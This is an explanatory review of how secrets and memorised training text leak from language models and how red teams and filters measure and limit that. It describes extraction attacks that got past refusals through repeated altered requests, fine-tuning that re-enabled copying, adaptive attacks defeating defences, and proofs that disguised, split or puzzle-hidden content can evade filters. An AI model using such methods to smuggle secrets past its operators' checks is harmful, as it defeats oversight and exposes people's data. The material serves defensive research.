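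*SlotGuard* (Xia and Park, 2026) describes a program that intercepts such text on the user's computer. It replaces each key it recognises with a random string of the same format, sends the altered text to the model, and restores the real key only when a local tool needs it. The program generates the substitute independently of the key, so a model that leaked the substitute would reveal only the real key's format. In tests on artificial agent records, none of 852 planted credentials reached the model, while simpler methods exposed 23.5 per cent.

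The matching format also let the agents keep completing most tasks. On 200 tasks, four models succeeded 89.5 to 100 per cent of the time with SlotGuard and 93.5 to 100 per cent with the original text. When the researchers replaced sensitive values with generic labels, success fell to 2.5 per cent. However, SlotGuard can fail to recognise a secret, and Xia and Park have not yet tested it on real company records.

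A substitute doesn't help when the model needs the real information. For example, an assistant cannot arrange suitable medical appointments from a made-up diagnosis. It could load the health notes only for appointment requests, so that they cannot affect its other replies, but any message it writes with the notes in its context may still carry traces of them.

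## What can red-teaming show, and what can it not show?

Red-teaming can prove that a system leaks and indicate roughly how much effort a leak takes. It cannot prove that a system is safe, because a test covers only the attacks that the testers tried. In 2025, for example, researchers extracted nearly all of a Harry Potter novel from a commercial model that had refused their first requests for it.

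### How a red team works

The attackers may be the developer's own staff, hired specialists, academics or members of the public in a contest. They may also be programs. In *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026), for example, the attacker is a language model that revises its request after each reply.

The meaning of a red-teaming result depends on how much access the attackers had. *SoK* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a review of 272 studies of prompt security, distinguishes three levels. Black-box attackers can only exchange messages with the system, grey-box attackers also get limited signals such as token probabilities, and white-box attackers have the weights. A red team's failure to extract a string is better evidence of safety if the team had the weights than if it could only exchange messages.

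The team must also decide what counts as a leak. Counting a correct guess of the string as a leak, as in Lakera's password game, catches disguised leaks that a search for the exact string would miss.

Once the team has found a leak and reproduced it, engineers choose a repair. They can add a rule to the output filter, or use the exchange to train a classifier or the model's refusals. They can also keep the attack and rerun it on later versions, as OpenAI does with old jailbreaks. These repairs leave the secret where it was, so a different attack may still extract it. Removing a password from the system prompt fixes the cause, but removing a memorised string from the weights is much harder.

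To find leaks, a team can plant a secret and try to get it back, test the model on text from its training data, or search its output for anything sensitive.

### Planted secrets and the exposure formula

A tester can easily plant a secret in the context by putting a random code in the system prompt. To test the weights, a developer has to add the secret to the training data before training starts, perhaps in an invented sentence such as "Sam's locker code is 4821". Nicholas Carlini and colleagues introduced this kind of canary test in *The Secret Sharer* (2019) and applied it to Smart Compose, which suggests how to finish sentences in Gmail.

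The tester does not have to wait for the trained model to emit the code. Instead, a program computes the probability of the sentence with every possible code in it and ranks the codes from most to least probable. If $R$ is the set of candidates, the exposure of the secret $s$ is

$$\text{exposure}(s)=\log_2|R|-\log_2\text{rank}(s)$$

If a planted four-digit PIN ranks 25th among the 10,000 possible PINs, its exposure is $\log_2 10{,}000 - \log_2 25$, or about 8.6 bits. An attacker who guessed in the model's order would reach it on the 25th try, whereas guessing without the model would take about 5,000 tries on average.

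| Rank of the planted PIN | Exposure in bits | Chance of ranking this high without memorisation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.3 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 25 | 8.6 | 1 in 400 |
| 1,000 | 3.3 | 1 in 10 |
| 5,000 | 1.0 | 1 in 2 |

The last column is based on the assumption that a model that was not trained on a PIN is equally likely to give it any rank. A developer who plants 400 PINs should therefore expect about one of them to reach an exposure of 8.6 bits by chance.

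Exposure cannot exceed the secret's entropy, so a single PIN cannot provide very strong evidence of memorisation. A 128-bit key could, but nobody can rank all $2^{128}$ candidates, so the tester can score a random sample instead. If the planted key scores better than a million random keys, its exposure is probably about 20 bits or more. Carlini and colleagues estimated higher values by fitting a curve to the sampled scores.

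Even an exposure of 20 bits leaves 108 bits of a 128-bit key unknown. Exposure describes the model's probabilities and doesn't account for the finished product's refusals and filters, which may stop the string from appearing.

### Known text and the length of a match

Outsiders cannot add canaries to a commercial model's training data, so they usually test the model on text that the developer probably used. They then have to show that a match comes from memory. Cooper and colleagues describe an earlier method that failed to show this. It searched for a prompt that made the model output a chosen sentence, and counted the sentence as memorised if the prompt was shorter than the sentence. With Llama 2 13B, the method counted a famous line from the ice hockey player Wayne Gretzky as memorised, but it did the same for a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the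 model's training.

Their comparison with similar text that the model cannot have seen avoids this error. If $c$ of $N$ such control texts score at least as high as the suspected text, the test computes

$$\hat p=\frac{1+c}{N+1}$$

Suppose a tester compares a real phone number with 999 invented ones and the model assigns the real one the highest probability. Then $\hat p$ is 0.001. If the number was not in the training data and the comparison is fair, the chance of such a result is at most 1 in 1,000. For a canary compared with every other candidate, exposure is $-\log_2\hat p$. A high $\hat p$ does not show that the model has forgotten the text, because another prompt might still elicit it.

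Many studies rely on the length of a match to rule out chance. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) gives the usual minimum as 50 tokens, or roughly 37 words. This rule suits novels but would exclude almost every password, phone number and card number. A red team looking for short secrets needs to compare its results with controls, or use a planted string too random to appear by chance.

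### How GPT-2 and ChatGPT gave up personal data

An open search starts with no particular secret in mind. Carlini and another group of colleagues ran one on GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, for *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021). They generated 600,000 pieces of text and used several scores to select those most likely to be memorised. One score picked out text to which GPT-2 gave a far higher probability than a smaller model did. They checked 1,800 pieces by hand and, with OpenAI's help, confirmed that 604 contained memorised training text.

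Most of the 604 leaked examples were harmless, including news, licences and computer code. But 46 named people in text other than news, and 32 gave contact details, about half of them for private individuals. The examples can't show how often the model leaks text in ordinary use, because the researchers chose the most suspicious output to examine.

ChatGPT seemed safer than GPT-2 because OpenAI had trained it to hold a conversation, and chat models do not usually continue a fragment of text. In 2023 Milad Nasr, Carlini and others found a kind of repetitive request that made it stop responding conversationally and emit training data about 150 times as often as usual. For about $200, they collected more than 10,000 distinct passages that matched text on the web for at least 50 tokens. About 17 per cent of the outputs they tested for personal information contained memorised personal details,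 such as phone numbers and email addresses.

They told OpenAI about the attack in August 2023 and published it in November. In early December the news site 404 Media reported that ChatGPT had begun answering such requests with a warning of a possible breach of its terms. The warning blocked a known attack but did not remove the memorised text from the model. According to Cooper, Javier Rando and colleagues weakened ChatGPT's chat behaviour in 2024 using OpenAI's own customisation service, and extracted pieces of *New York Times* articles.

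### Books from four commercial models

Researchers had already extracted whole books from open-weight models. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested whether commercial safeguards would prevent this. They ran their tests on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 in August and September 2025.

In the first phase, the researchers gave a model part of a book's opening, usually a sentence or two, and asked it to continue. They moved to the second phase only if an unbroken run of correct words covered at least 60 per cent of the part they had held back. Gemini and Grok complied straight away. Claude and GPT-4.1 refused, so a program sent randomly altered versions of the request, up to 10,000 of them, until one worked.

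In the second phase, the researchers repeatedly asked the model to continue, without supplying any more of the book. They stopped when the model refused or reached an ending, or when they used up their budget of requests.

To measure the result, they used near-verbatim recall, which counts only long matches in the right order:

1. A program finds runs of words that are identical in the book and the output.
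2. It joins neighbouring runs separated by no more than two words, then discards anything shorter than 20 words.
3. It joins the remaining runs across gaps of up to ten words, then discards anything shorter than 100 words.
4. It adds up the matching words that are left, $m$, and divides by the number of words in the book, $|B|$:

$$\text{near-verbatim recall}=\frac{m}{|B|}$$

This strict measure does not count an isolated exact copy of 90 words or the differing words inside a joined passage. The table gives the results for the first Harry Potter book.

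| Model | Altered requests before it complied | Recall | Longest passage | Cost of second phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None needed | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | None needed | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

These figures do not rank the models by safety, because each comes from a single run and the researchers chose different settings for each model to extract as much text as they could. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, but it produced more when they restarted at each chapter and retried after refusals. Its 4.0 per cent therefore measures how much of the book one procedure extracted rather than how much the model had memorised.

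The researchers tried 13 books, mostly ones that Llama 3.1 70B was known to have memorised heavily, and recall was 10 per cent or less in most cases. But Claude reproduced more than 94 per cent of each of four books: the Harry Potter novel, *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. No model got through the first phase with *The Duchess War*, or with a novel published in July 2025 and used as a control. A low percentage can still be a lot of text. The 1.3 per cent of *A Game of Thrones* that Grok reproduced comes to about 3,700 words.

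These results show that a commercial system's refusals and filters can fail to block memorised text for hundreds of requests in a row. The text came from famous novels, which appear many times in training data, so the same models might not output a password that appeared there only once.

Ahmed and colleagues notified the four companies on 9 September 2025, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged it. By 29 November Anthropic no longer offered Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its chat product, though the researchers do not say that their findings were the reason. On 9 December, after the 90 days the researchers had allowed for repairs, the procedure still worked on some of the systems. Nobody appears to have published the same test on the models that have replaced these four.

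Anthropic told the *Financial Times* that the jailbreak was impractical for normal users and took more effort than buying the book (Heikkilä, 2026, *AIs can generate near-verbatim copies of novels from training data*). The other three companies did not respond. The cost of extracting the book from Claude supports Anthropic's point, but extracting three quarters of it from Gemini cost $2.44 and required no jailbreak. The comparison with buying a book also does not apply to credentials or private records, which nobody can legitimately buy.

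### What customers can bring out by fine-tuning

Some companies let customers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1 to turn plot summaries into full passages. They then gave the models summaries of books left out of the fine-tuning.

Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o never copied more than 26 words in a row from any of the 81 test books. Afterwards, the longest copied passages exceeded 460 words. After fine-tuning only on Haruki Murakami's novels, the models reproduced text by more than 30 other authors, while fine-tuning on computer-generated stories had little effect. This suggests that fine-tuning restored the models' ability to reproduce text from their original training.

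The paper's most striking claim, that the models reproduced as much as 85 to 90 per cent of a book, is much weaker. Cooper, who also worked on the study of commercial models, objects that the figure includes matches of only five words. The researchers generated 100 outputs for every excerpt, or roughly 100 times as much text as the book, and matched each output against the whole book. The summaries could also give away some of the wording. Liu and colleagues removed five-word overlaps with the prompt, and report that comparisons with unrelated books gave much lower scores. Cooper replies that they needed to run the procedure on books that were not in the models' training data.

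Cooper accepts the passages of hundreds of words as genuine, and these show that testing the ordinary chat product can miss memorised text. A developer that sells fine-tuning therefore has to test the fine-tuned models as well. Output filters can still help with fine-tuned models, since they lowered some of the scores for Gemini.

### How often models leak without an attack

An extraction test measures what a determined attacker can get. Most users never attack a model, so developers also need to know how often it reproduces training text without an attack. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) call this the model's propensity and compare it with what the same model reproduces under attack.

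The researchers tested Comma, OLMo 3 32B and DFM Decoder, a version of Comma trained further on mostly Danish text. All three have public training data, so a program could search it for every output. In the attack, the researchers gave a model the first 50 tokens of a training document. The other inputs contained no training passages, and some contained no text at all. The table shows how many outputs contained at least 50 consecutive tokens of training text, with ranges across the models and collections.

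| Input | Outputs with a long match |
|---|---|
| Everyday sentences | 0.4–0.9% |
| Sentences resembling the training data | 1.4–2.8% |
| Opening of a training document (attack) | 9.0–13.6% |
| No prompt | 1.9–41.4% |

If $f_p$ is the rate without an attack and $f_c$ the rate under attack, the propensity score is

$$\frac{f_p}{f_p+f_c}$$

A score of 0.5 means the two rates are equal. If ordinary sentences produce long matches 1 per cent of the time and the attack does so 9 per cent of the time, the score is 0.1. Two models can have the same score but leak very different amounts, so Barmina and colleagues also report both rates.

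The high rates without a prompt came mostly from licences, templates and code. But even when the researchers counted only passages that occur once in the training data, 6.6 per cent of Comma's outputs without a prompt reproduced such a passage, compared with 5.1 per cent under attack. An attack test therefore does not set an upper limit on accidental copying.

Only 1.0 to 2.2 per cent of the attack's outputs correctly continued the document in the prompt, so most of the long matches came from other documents. A red team that checked only for the expected continuation would have missed those matches.

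The experiment used models without chat training and did not sample real users' requests, so its rates do not apply directly to a product like ChatGPT. It also did not count matches as short as a phone number. According to heise online's *Autocomplete*, researchers at ETH Zurich found that up to 15 per cent of commercial models' output matched text on the internet. They compared the output with a snapshot of the web because the companies do not release their training data. Such matches can include stock phrases.

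Rijo (2026), in *Explaining regurgitation*, mentions a far lower rate, 0.00012 per cent, which is disputed in court. If that were the share of replies containing copied text, about 1,200 replies in every billion would still contain it.

An operator needs to know how often a model discloses sensitive strings both in ordinary use and under attack, because the two rates can lead to different decisions. Suppose a model gives out a stranger's address in one of every million ordinary replies, but in one of every 50 replies to a particular attack. The operator can use the first rate to estimate how many people accidental disclosures are likely to affect. The second rate means that someone looking for that address would probably have it within an hour. Blocking the attack would not prevent the accidental disclosures.

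### What a clean result rules out

If each attempt independently causes a leak with probability $p$, all $n$ attempts stay clean with probability $(1-p)^n$, as with repeated sampling. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of $p$ at which a clean result would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from $-\ln 0.05$, which is 2.996.

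| Attempts without a leak | Upper bound on the leak rate | Leaks per million attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 15,000 | 0.02% | 200 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

Deep and colleagues report 15,000 trials of their output filter without a leak, a result still consistent with a leak in one of every 5,000 attempts. At that rate, an attacker who made 5,000 attempts would have a 63 per cent chance of at least one success.

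GPT-4.1 began to reproduce the Harry Potter book only after 5,179 altered requests. A red team that stopped after 1,000 would have found nothing and could have put the success rate below 0.3 per cent. That estimate would probably have been correct, but anyone willing to let the program run longer could still have extracted the book.

The bound also assumes that future attacks resemble the ones in the test. A million failed requests in English are weak evidence about requests in another language. Attempts are also not independent when an attacker builds each one on earlier ones, and a long run of failures can end suddenly once the attacker finds a promising approach.

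The choice of planted secret also affects the result. If 15,000 replies each contained one random four-digit number, a planted PIN would appear about 1.5 times by chance. A long random code avoids such false alarms. But researchers have recovered PINs from replies that never contained them, so testing only with long codes could make the system look safer for PINs than it is. A team that wants to protect PINs has to plant PINs and compare the results with those from a model that wasn't given one.

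### Attackers who adapt

Many developers test defences on a fixed list of known attacks. This takes little effort and makes it easy to compare versions, but it doesn't show how a defence performs against an attacker who can learn from each reply where it is weak and concentrate on that.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection (instructions hidden in text that the model reads), using attacks designed for each defence. The attacks came from automated search, attacker models trained by trial and error, and a contest with more than 500 participants. They got past all 12 defences, with success rates above 90 per cent for most, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero.

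*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) cites another study in which adaptive attacks got past all eight defences tested. Most of this work concerns harmful instructions and hijacked agents, so it is only indirect evidence about the protection of secrets. But Deep and colleagues also saw defences fail with planted credentials, after dozens or hundreds of rounds, even though those defences had passed short tests.

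Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a lot of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could fail, not how much computing power an attack would need. A defence that fails against such an attack may still stop casual attackers, so it may be good enough to protect a discount code but not a hospital's database password.

A low success rate can also mean that the model was too weak to do what the attacker asked. Hong and colleagues tested 11 models against 20 attacks and found that some models resisted disguised requests because they failed to follow them. Similarly, a weak model might keep a password secret only because it cannot rewrite it in the form the attacker wants. If the operator switches to a more capable model, the old test result may no longer hold. Hong and colleagues also found that the measured success rate could change when they gave an automated judge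 different information about the same replies.

### What developers publish about privacy tests

Developers usually describe their tests in a system card or technical report released with the model. Ahmed and colleagues, citing the reports on Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3, note that when developers measure memorisation in these documents, they most often use the standard extraction test with a 50-token prompt. The test is useful for comparing base models, but a chat model may score low more because of its conversational training than because it has memorised little text.

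OpenAI's account of its tests on GPT-6 Astra is mainly about misuse, and readers cannot work out from it how often the model would reveal a planted password or a stranger's address.

Google tested Gemma 3, a family of open-weight models from 2025, for memorised personal data. It ran the standard test, passed the memorised output through an automated detector of sensitive information, and reported that the detector found none. The test would have missed any personal data that the detector missed, such as a name or an unusually written phone number.

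## Could a perfect filter exist?

A perfect filter can exist for a fixed list of exact strings. A program that searches every reply for a listed password finds every occurrence and raises no false alarms. A system that gives everyone the same answer to every question is also safe, but useless. Several theorems show that, under certain assumptions, a useful system cannot block every reply from which someone could recover a secret, including replies that disguise the secret or give away only part of it. An ordinary chatbot meets only some of those assumptions.

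Suppose the shop's support assistant has a database password in its system prompt, never writes more than 500 tokens, and sends each reply through a filter that has a copy of the password.

### What a perfect filter would have to achieve

A reader learns nothing about the password if every reply is equally probable whatever the password is. For any reply $y$ to a given request, and any two possible passwords $s$ and $s'$, this means

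$$P(y\mid s)=P(y\mid s')$$

If the two sides differ for even one pair of passwords, a reader who knows how the assistant behaves can tell those two passwords apart by collecting enough replies, just as researchers recovered PINs from lists of random numbers. But if the two sides are always equal, the operator could replace the password in the system prompt with a made-up one, and customers would get the same replies with the same probabilities. So a filter can be perfect in this sense only if the replies do not depend on the secret, which means the model did not need the secret to write them.

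### Any string can come out

Unrestricted sampling can emit any string that fits within the length limit. Softmax, the formula that temperature sampling adjusts, makes each token's probability proportional to the exponential of its score. The exponential of any finite number is positive, so every token, and therefore every string, has a positive probability after every prompt. Training cannot reduce that probability to exactly zero, though a computer may round it to zero.

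Top-k and nucleus sampling can give a string a probability of exactly zero, but only for particular prompts. No choice of $k$ or $q$ guarantees that at least one of the string's tokens will be excluded after every prompt.

The argument proves little, because a positive probability can be extremely small. If the highest and lowest scores differ by at most 30 and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, each token has a probability of at least $e^{-30}/100{,}000$, or about $10^{-18}$. For a key of 32 tokens, the lower bound is about $10^{-577}$. The argument also applies to a model that has never received the key and has practically no chance of guessing it, so it shows only that a model could emit the key, not that it could disclose a key it had received.

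Wolf and colleagues (2024) proved a stronger result in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*. They showed that if a model has any chance of behaving badly, some prompt can make its expected behaviour as bad as one likes, however good it is on average. For a random key that the model has never received, such a prompt might have to contain the key, so an attacker who could write the prompt would already know it. The result is more worrying for the shop, because the password is already in the assistant's context and the prompt only has to get the model to copy it.

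### Secrets in disguise

The shop's filter looks for a particular sequence of characters. A filter that checked the meaning of replies would also block those containing an altered form of the password. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) proved that no such filter can work if users can have the model disguise its answers in any reversible way they choose.

Their theorem assumes that the model can carry out any reversible transformation of its answer, and that the user may know how to undo it when the filter does not. It also assumes that a disguised forbidden text is still forbidden if the recipient can recover the original. For any permitted reply and any forbidden one, some reversible transformation turns the forbidden reply into the permitted one, and the user may have asked for that transformation. The filter must therefore block the permitted reply too. The same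 reasoning applies to every other reply, so the filter has to permit everything or nothing.

The theorem covers the shop's assistant in one respect, because it holds for replies of limited length. Having a copy of the password doesn't help the filter, because it doesn't know the transformation used to disguise it. The theorem assumes that models can carry out such transformations, but real models cannot do all of them reliably. Glukhov and colleagues expect the assumption to become more realistic as models gain tools such as code interpreters. The theorem also concerns filters that judge the reply alone, and a filter that also reads the request might notice the instruction to disguise the answer.

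The standard is also so strict that the filter must block an ordinary delivery update, because the update could be a prearranged code for the password. An operator who accepts a small risk can let the update through, but then the filter is no longer perfect.

### Secrets in pieces

A user can also collect a forbidden text in parts, each of which is harmless. *Position* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024), the published version of the same work, gives the example of malicious software whose components all have legitimate uses. A filter that checks each reply separately cannot detect how the user will combine the replies, especially if the user spreads the requests over several accounts. The filter also cannot block the smallest parts, because a model barred from writing single letters or digits can write almost nothing.

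Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that this often requires a knowledgeable user. A model that will print any letter doesn't help if the user must already know the forbidden text to put the letters in order. Passwords are an easier target because the assistant can supply the right characters and the user needs to know only their positions.

Even a system that can give only two answers discloses one bit of the secret per reply if the attacker can make the choice between them depend on that bit. With $m$ permitted answers, a reply can disclose up to $\log_2 m$ bits. The table gives the fewest replies that could identify a secret this way.

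| Permitted answers | Bits per reply | Four-digit PIN | 128-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 14 replies | 128 replies |
| 100 | 6.6 | 2 replies | 20 replies |
| 1,000,000 | 19.9 | 1 reply | 7 replies |

The shop could therefore replace free text with 100 approved answers and still leak the password, if the model choosing among them has the password and follows the attacker's instructions. High entropy protects the password much less here than against guessing, because the attacker reads it out through the model's choices instead of searching for it.

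### A limit on what readers learn

Since an absolute ban fails, one could limit the amount of information that escapes. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, measure a leak by how far it raises the attacker's belief in the correct answer. If the attacker gives the correct answer a probability of $p_0$ before the conversation and $p_1$ after it, the leakage is

$$p_1\log_2\frac{p_1}{p_0}$$

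An attacker whose belief in the right PIN rises from one in 10,000 to one half gains about 6.1 bits on this measure. The factor $p_1$ gives more weight to leaks that leave the attacker confident. A rise from 0.1 to 0.9 counts a hundred times as much as one from 0.001 to 0.009, although both are ninefold increases.

For long keys, the weighting can understate the risk of a partial disclosure. If a reply discloses half of a 128-bit key, the attacker's belief in the right key rises from $2^{-128}$ to $2^{-64}$, and the measured leakage is close to zero. But an attacker who gets the other half elsewhere will have the whole key.

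One mechanism keeps expected leakage below a chosen limit by sometimes returning an empty reply. Suppose a reply could disclose one bit and the operator allows an average of 0.1 bits per reply. If the decision to withhold a reply doesn't depend on the secret, the system has to withhold nine replies out of ten, including those to honest customers. Even then, 133 requests could disclose a whole PIN on average.

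Glukhov, Han and colleagues prove that any mechanism with such a guarantee makes the model less useful. They assume that the attacker has a limited number of queries and that the operator can bound how much each reply would reveal to the attacker. Limits on length don't affect the result, so it covers the shop's assistant if the operator can calculate that bound. The model becomes less useful because the same information, such as facts about chemistry, can serve good and bad purposes. Customers have no use for a database password, so they lose nothing when the assistant withholds it, but withholding every reply that might hint at the password could make the assistant much less useful to them.

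### Why a weaker filter is at a disadvantage

Filters are usually much smaller than the models they protect, because a large filter would be slow and expensive. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that this difference can make a filter that screens requests ineffective.

Their proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but slow to solve. The maker multiplies two large prime numbers $p$ and $q$ to get $n$, picks a starting number $r$, and asks for the result of squaring it $t$ times, keeping only the remainder after division by $n$:

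$$r^{2^t} \bmod n$$

With the primes 7 and 11, $n$ is 77, and squaring 2 ten times gives 16 modulo 77. The maker can take a shortcut by dividing $2^{10}=1{,}024$ by $(7-1)\times(11-1)=60$, keeping the remainder, 4, and computing $2^4=16$. For large primes, cryptographers believe that anyone without $p$ and $q$ has to do all the squarings one after another, and that extra processors do not help.

In the proof, the attacker locks a harmful instruction inside such a puzzle and makes the result look like random bits. A program then uses those bits, in place of real random choices, to write an innocent-looking request. The model recovers the bits from the request, solves the puzzle and follows the instruction. A filter without enough time to solve the puzzle cannot distinguish the request from a harmless one.

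The theorem assumes that secure time-lock puzzles exist, that honest requests are varied enough to hide a puzzle, and that the filter runs much faster than the model. Under these assumptions, for some models no such filter can separate harmful requests from honest ones. Under more standard cryptographic assumptions, even a filter that runs longer than the model fails if the attacker and the model share a secret key or the model has a public key. A filter that rewrites requests instead of rejecting them also fails if the attacker and the model share a key and can mark requests in a way that survives the rewriting.

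The theorem does not show that the shop's filter must fail. That filter checks replies, not requests, and the proof uses a model built to look for hidden puzzles. Ball and colleagues admit that this model is contrived, but answer that contrived weaknesses have mattered before. In 2016 a thief took more than $60 million from the cryptocurrency network Ethereum by exploiting a flaw that had seemed merely theoretical. This is a good reason to take the theorem seriously, but it is not evidence that any deployed chatbot solves hidden puzzles.

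The theorem also requires the filter to do far less computation than the model. If solving the puzzle takes $t$ steps, the theorem covers filters that take far fewer than $t^{\varepsilon}$ steps, for some $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1. If $\varepsilon$ were one half and the puzzle took a trillion steps, the theorem would cover only filters that take far fewer than a million. It would not cover a filter that did a tenth of the model's work. The version published in 2026, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues), concludes that developers must invest at least as much in safety as in capability, which is a stronger claim than the proof supports.

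Small filters have trouble with disguised requests in practice. Llama Guard 2, a filter with 8 billion parameters, let through 34 per cent of 1,097 known jailbreak prompts as written, and between 66 and 88 per cent when researchers disguised them in five simple ways. A second filter, ShieldGemma, let through 79 per cent as written and between 78 and 92 per cent when disguised. Undoing these disguises takes very little computation, so the filters may have failed because they lacked suitable training rather than computing time.

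Ball and colleagues also prove a theorem about output filters from a different premise, that the harm in a reply is difficult to judge. They construct a model whose harmful replies look just like another model's harmless ones, and a measure of harm that takes far longer to compute than the model or the filter has time for. No efficient filter can then pick out the harmful replies, even if it has more computing time than the model. The reader can recover the harmful content by working on the reply for longer, whereas the user in the 2023 theorem relied on knowing how to undo the disguise.

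They point out that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. A reply that contains the shop's password word for word is very easy to recognise, so the theorem does not apply to it. The theorem becomes relevant only if the model hides the password in innocent-looking text.

### Policies that no algorithm can decide

Some rules are impossible for any filter to enforce perfectly. Suppose the assistant can write programs, and the operator wants to block any program that would print the password when run. A program could compute the password without containing it. It could also run a long calculation first and print the password only if the calculation finishes. To classify every such program correctly, a filter would have to determine whether any given calculation finishes, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can do this. Rice's theorem, from 1953,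 extends the result to every non-trivial question about what a program computes.

Glukhov and colleagues applied Rice's theorem to filters in 2023. In November 2026, Amer, Kinczel and Long worked out when a perfect output filter exists in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*. They call a filter exact if it blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. If a model can produce every finite string, an exact filter exists if and only if an algorithm can decide which strings the policy forbids.

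An algorithm that decides which strings the policy forbids can serve as the filter, which proves one half of the claim. For the other half, suppose that an exact filter exists. We can then classify any string by trying one prompt and set of random choices after another until the model produces that string, then checking whether the filter blocks it. The search always ends because the model can produce every string, so the search and the filter together form such an algorithm. If no such algorithm exists, every filter misjudges infinitely many strings, and a filter that blocks everything forbidden also blocks infinitely many harmless outputs.

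The theorem does not apply to the shop's assistant, because the assistant cannot produce every finite string. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are about $10^{2500}$ possible replies of 500 tokens. Because that number is finite, a table with the right verdict for each reply exists mathematically, though it is too large to write out. If the policy is undecidable, no single algorithm can construct the right filter for every length limit. The limit makes no difference to the simple rule "block any reply that contains this password", because a program can check a reply of any length in one pass.

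This does not contradict the 2023 theorem, which rules out a filter even for short replies, because the two define "forbidden" differently. Amer and colleagues assume a fixed set of forbidden strings, while in the 2023 theorem whether a string is forbidden depends on what the recipient can decode, which the filter cannot determine from the reply.

Amer and colleagues also prove that a system can sometimes enforce a rule exactly by watching what a program does. For example, a monitor can stop a program when it tries to open the password file, even though no filter can always predict from the program's text whether it will. The monitor must observe every action and be able to prevent it. A monitor does not help if the forbidden act is sending a text that no algorithm can classify.

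### The worst case and the ordinary case

The theorem is compatible with a low error rate in ordinary use, because a filter that fails on infinitely many strings may fail on none that a customer ever receives. Amer and colleagues describe a filter that passes only the harmless replies in a finite set that covers 99.9 per cent of what the assistant writes. It never lets a forbidden reply through, and it wrongly blocks less than 0.1 per cent of replies. Such a filter exists for every policy, decidable or not, but to build it, someone would have to judge each reply in the set correctly.

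But attackers do not use a system in the ordinary way. They look for the rare replies that a filter misjudges, and once they find one they can use it repeatedly. If a share $\alpha$ of uses come from attackers, who succeed with probability $\sigma$ and cause a loss of at least $\lambda$ each time, the expected loss per use is at least

$$\alpha\,\sigma\,\lambda$$

Suppose one use in 100,000 is an attack, one attack in ten succeeds, and a stolen database costs the shop $1 million. The expected loss is then at least $1 per use, even if the filter never makes a mistake with an honest customer.

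How much a theorem matters in practice depends on whether attackers can find the failures it predicts. Glukhov and colleagues accept that attackers may be unable to find or exploit the cases that no algorithm can decide, but they think attackers could reliably use disguised and divided answers. The 2024 contest, in which attackers broke all 44 defences, supports them. An operator protecting a password has much more reason to worry about such answers than about Rice's theorem or time-lock puzzles.

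Amer and colleagues recommend specifying a tolerated error rate for rules that nobody can enforce exactly, along with the kind of use and the attacker to which that rate applies. They also warn that unnecessary blocks can be harmful, since a filter may withhold information that someone needs for their safety.

### Why "4821" is harder to protect than a key

The main difficulty with filtering low-entropy strings is that the filter also blocks harmless text. Suppose a bank's assistant must never reveal a customer's PIN, and the bank has 50,000 customers with random four-digit PINs. About 99.3 per cent of all four-digit numbers are then somebody's PIN, so a filter that banned every customer's PIN would ban nearly all four-digit years, prices and order numbers. If each customer had a random 128-bit key instead, the filter would ban fewer than one in $10^{33}$ of the possible keys, too few for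 customers to notice.

The bank could check each reply against only the PIN of the customer whose account it concerns. If that PIN is 4821 and each reply contains one random four-digit number, the filter wrongly blocks about one reply in 10,000. Those blocks also let an attacker confirm a guess of the PIN.

Whether "4821" is a secret also depends on the rest of the conversation. It discloses nothing if it is the number of a bus stop. The word "yes" discloses the whole PIN if the customer has just guessed it correctly. A filter that read the whole conversation could handle both cases, but it would have to judge replies by their meaning, and answers that disguise the PIN or split it up could defeat it. Guarantees such as near access-freeness limit how much training on the PIN raises the model's chance of producing it, so they don't need a ban.

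Any service that checks PINs unavoidably discloses some information, because it has to respond differently to right and wrong ones. If a bank locks the account after three wrong attempts, a thief still has three chances in 10,000 of guessing a random four-digit PIN. Three guesses at a random 128-bit key would succeed about once in $10^{38}$ cases.

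## How much protection do several layers give together?

Several layers protect a secret much better than one only if they fail on different attacks. In one recent test, two language models that checked the same actions shared about half of their misses, while a language model and a set of fixed rules failed together no more often than chance would predict. Neither combination protects a password as well as keeping it away from the model.

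### The arithmetic of independent and shared failures

Suppose that three layers each miss 10 per cent of attacks, and that one layer's failure makes the others no more likely to fail. An attack gets through only if all three miss it:

$$0.1\times0.1\times0.1=0.001$$

The stack therefore lets through 0.1 per cent of attacks.

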